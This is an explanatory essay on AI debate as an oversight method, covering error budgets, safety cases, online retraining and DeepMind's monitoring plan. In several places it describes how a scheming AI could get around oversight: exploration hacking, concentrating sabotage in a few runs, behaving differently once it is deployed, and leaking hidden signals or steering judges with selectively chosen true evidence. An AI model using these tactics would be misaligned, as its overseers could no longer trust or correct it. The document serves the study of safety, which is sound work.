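Suppose theory and measurements together show that a company's debates accept a wrong result in at most 1 percent of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, that allows about 100 errors. Whether the company can tolerate them depends mainly on whether it can undo them.

### Repairable and irreversible errors

If each task saves two hours of human work, 10,000 tasks save 20,000 hours. If 100 of those tasks contain errors, the company comes out ahead as long as the average error takes less than 200 hours to find and repair. A faulty change to a program will often meet this condition, because programmers can restore the earlier version. But they have to notice the fault first, ideally before other people build on it. An error that rests on an obfuscated argument may do lasting damage because nobody finds it, even if it would be easy to undo.

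Some errors are irreversible even when people notice them at once. A company cannot take back a secret that it has published, for example. Suppose each of the 10,000 tasks could cause an irreversible error, and the company will accept at most a 1 percent chance that any of them does. If each task fails independently with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 ≤ 0.01

and p can be at most about one in a million. With a failure rate of 1 percent per task, the company would be practically certain to suffer at least one irreversible error.

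The allowed rate depends on the number of irreversible decisions. The last column uses the earlier rule that 3/n is the upper limit after n debates without a failure:

| Irreversible decisions | Highest failure rate per decision | Failure-free test debates for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | about 300 |
| 10 | 0.1 percent | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 percent | about 30,000 |
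| 10,000 | 0.0001 percent | about 3 million |

A company could try to keep irreversible decisions rare. But an average failure rate of 1 percent over 10,000 tasks allows 100 failures, so if ten of those tasks were dangerous, all ten could still fail.

Learning algorithms often try uncertain options because later gains can make up for early mistakes. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this reasoning fails when a mistake is irreparable, and that an agent with too little evidence should then prefer inaction. The default-to-unclear rule applies the same caution to debate, and likewise works only where inaction is fairly harmless.

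*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that people need to care only about average behavior over long periods. If one decision can do at most ρ damage, and the system makes k decisions before its developers can retrain it on the results, it can do about ρk damage before its behavior changes. For example, if a decision can cost at most $1,000 and retraining takes effect after 50 decisions, the system can do $50,000 of damage. The situation is low-stakes if this amount is small compared with everything at stake. A low-stakes situation also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

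### A safety case that allows some errors

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the AI researcher in a sealed data center that sends out a paper after each run. They wanted to rule out sabotage, such as papers with false results. Their argument makes four claims:

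1. Training has taught the system to debate well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the system.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about training could fail through exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test keeps one debater fixed and trains its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say they do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

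The argument that good debaters give right answers relies on comparing debate with a procedure too large to run, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. For the argument to hold, debates must reach nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers must be mostly true. Obfuscation undermines the comparison because a debate that follows one path through the arguments might miss a false claim at the end of another path, which the full procedure would reach.

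Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, so honest answers need stable arguments. They had no evidence yet that answers to AI research questions have such arguments, and left that part of the safety case blank. They expect reliable human judgments to be among the hardest parts to obtain. Even the full procedure could accept an argument that uses a word in different senses in different branches, as the physics debaters did with "the iceberg". Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, which catches this trick.

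### What continued training can repair

The claim that the error rate stays small depends on online training, which continues while the company uses the system. Debaters argue about every answer and action, and the company retrains the system on the verdicts every k steps. If new kinds of questions make the system less honest, it loses reward and should adapt.

Christiano's analysis suggests how much this adaptation costs. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, should grow no faster than ρk√T. (The proof covers simpler models than neural networks, but Christiano expects a similar result for them.) Buhl and colleagues add a term ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of wrong answers that remains even when the debaters play well. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1 percent, and ignoring constant factors, the two terms are:

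| Decisions | Loss while the system adapts | Loss from remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million |

Errors made while the system adapts become negligible per decision, but the remaining errors stay at 1 percent however long training continues. Retraining can correct only behavior that the debates penalize. If an obfuscated argument wins, retraining makes the system more likely to use another one.

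### How many bad actions sabotage takes

The deployment has to tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error does as much damage as a skilled saboteur could do. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take at least Z bad actions within one run, because the paper has to survive repeated debates. Resetting the data center after each run is meant to stop the system from building on earlier sabotage.

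Suppose a run has 100 actions, 1 percent of actions are bad, and Z is 5. The average run has one bad action, and if bad actions occur independently, about 0.3 percent of runs have five or more.

A system that chose when to misbehave could do far more damage with the same error rate. Over 1,000 runs, it would perform 100,000 actions, 1,000 of them bad. By putting five bad actions into each of 200 runs, it could sabotage 20 percent of the papers. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues also warn that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same system carries them all out.

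The argument fails when a single bad action could cause a disaster, because retraining would come too late and a system that behaved well in training might behave differently when it matters. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the system carries one out, but expect this to solve only part of the problem. They do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

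### What a false rejection costs in the sketch

When a question has no stable argument, prover-estimator debate is supposed to return no answer. For the company, this means throwing away a paper that took 12 hours to produce. If only one paper in ten passed, a single data center would still deliver one every five days, and each would replace one or two weeks of human work. False rejections therefore do fairly little harm here, apart from the wasted computing and judging.

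Rejecting true papers can make the accepted papers less reliable. Suppose each run produces one paper, 10 percent of papers are false, and debates let 1 percent of the false ones through. If debates accept every true paper, the company needs 1,000 runs to get 900 true papers, and it also accepts one false paper. If debates accept only a tenth of the true papers, the company needs 10,000 runs to get 900, and it also accepts ten false ones.

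Some kinds of papers would also be rejected more often than others. Buhl and colleagues note that research taste and research plans may be hard to defend step by step, so the company might get plenty of papers about clear experimental results and few about which experiments are worth doing.

### Debate in Google DeepMind's safety plan

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has two lines of defense against AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. Developers first try to train a system that pursues the intended goals. In case that fails, they also treat the system like an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

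Debate belongs mainly to the first line, as the leading example of amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Ideally, people would give feedback as good as if they understood all of the system's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. The team planned to focus most on debate because it could study parts of the method mathematically before superhuman systems exist, and other parts with current language models. The team was less hopeful about understanding and controlling how models generalize from flawed supervision.

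The plan describes obfuscated arguments as an active research problem and says that debate cannot achieve its purpose if honest debaters cannot efficiently answer bad-faith arguments. It also warns that oversight too demanding to apply to every action may prevent harm in the average case but miss rare failures. For example, a system might behave well throughout training and turn harmful once it has strong evidence that it is in real use.

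AI monitors that use less compute are meant to cover the remaining actions and pass suspicious or unclear cases to stronger checks, which could include debate. The second line of defense could then limit the damage when a debate's judge accepts a false claim. It should work better against a forbidden action, such as copying files out of a data center, than against a false research result, which causes harm when people believe it.

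Most of this is still a plan. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented example of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production. It also notes that nobody has demonstrated a complete safety case based on monitoring and restricting a possibly hostile system.

### Whether a lower error rate is enough

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem*, argues that the central difficulty is how much human time oversight takes. With enough time, people could work out whether almost any single action of an early, powerful AI system was good, but the system takes far too many actions for people to examine each one this closely. On this view, oversight is worth having if it produces better judgments for the same amount of human time, and debate can do this without catching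 every flaw.

Debate may also need less computation than it seems to. In the model pairs where an opponent helped the judge, Elasky and colleagues found that one critique provided most of the benefit and further rounds made no measurable difference. Simpler alternatives aren't obviously better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that showing the judge two solutions to compare, or making the proposer write numbered steps, worked worse than training a lone proposer in the ordinary way.

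A lower failure rate can help even with irreversible decisions. If debate cuts the rate from 2 to 1 percent, the chance of at least one disaster in ten such decisions falls from 18 to 10 percent. This is a gain if the company would have made the decisions anyway. But if it makes them only because the debates seem reassuring, debate has raised the risk from zero to 10 percent.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which shares three of its four authors with the safety case sketch, raises a further problem. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

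The paper considers research that is supposed to show whether the next AI system is safe. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds one. Even ten supporting papers add little protection if they all depend on the same false assumption.

A company that withdraws a paper may not be able to reverse a decision the paper supported. This matters for the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who hope that carefully confined systems could do the research needed to prevent later, more dangerous ones from causing a catastrophe. Debated papers are much safer as a source of ideas that people then test than as the main evidence for releasing a new system.

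Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, in which case the errors that remain would do little harm. That may be true of mistakes caused by carelessness or ordinary bias, but it is less convincing for obfuscated arguments, because a flaw that nobody can locate is just as hard to find when the consequences are severe. A capable system that wanted to cause harm would have good reason to use such arguments where they would do the most damage.

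### True evidence that steers the judge

Debaters can influence a judge even when every verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the debater who says so deserves to win, but that debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

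A debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could talk about rusted bolts and missed inspections and leave out equally good evidence of a design fault. The judge would correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but might also blame the maintenance crew. The opponent has little reason to mention the design fault, since it is further evidence that the bridge is unsafe. The debater has similar freedom in choosing the order and wording of true statements.

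A correct answer can unintentionally reveal other information. Suppose a task is to find any marked entry in a long list. If some hidden fact is true, three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list; otherwise only a quarter are. Someone starts at even odds and sees one marked entry, chosen at random from all of them. If it is in the second half, they should now be 75 percent confident that the fact is true. A system that picks its entries deliberately can send a stronger signal while still giving only correct answers.

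Holland and colleagues proved a related result for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the proposer states how likely people are to say "yes" at each step. These probabilities only have to be roughly right. In the most favorable case, where K is 1, the challenger objects when a stated probability differs from its own estimate by at least 1/300. A proposer can therefore signal one of two answers to a hidden question by shifting all its probabilities up or down by almost 1/2,400, with almost no effect on its chance of winning.

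The information the transcript leaks about the hidden answer grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. With a shift this small, revealing most of the answer takes nearly six million steps, ignoring constant factors. The leak is small in short debates but can become substantial in the huge computations that debate is meant to check.

The theorem measures what an observer could learn from the transcript. It does not show that a person would notice the signal or form a false belief, and Holland and colleagues did not test this on people or models. The bridge example is closer to manipulation, but it depends on the debater's choice of evidence, which the theorem does not model directly.

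A partial remedy lets the challenger also object when the stated probabilities lean in one direction over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so the smallest shift this check reliably catches is proportional to 1/√W. Catching shifts smaller than the 1/2,400 in the example requires a window of more than 256 steps, and the judge has to check all of them. A proposer that alternated the direction of its shifts in a prearranged pattern might still escape detection. The check also doesn't make a debater mention the design fault.

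Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a paper in the safety case sketch contains untrue claims may miss claims that are true but misleading. Debating each action in the data center would help somewhat, because it might reveal why the system ran one experiment and not another. But a series of choices could do harm even if each was defensible. Christiano similarly warns that in low-stakes settings, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

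*Unexploitable Search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers tasks with many correct solutions, such as writing code or giving research advice. A system that is honest about every solution could still keep choosing the ones that serve its own aims. The paper proposes an additional zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the system does not exploit this freedom. Such a game would have to base rewards on which correct solution the system chooses, because a verdict of true or false does not distinguish between correct solutions.
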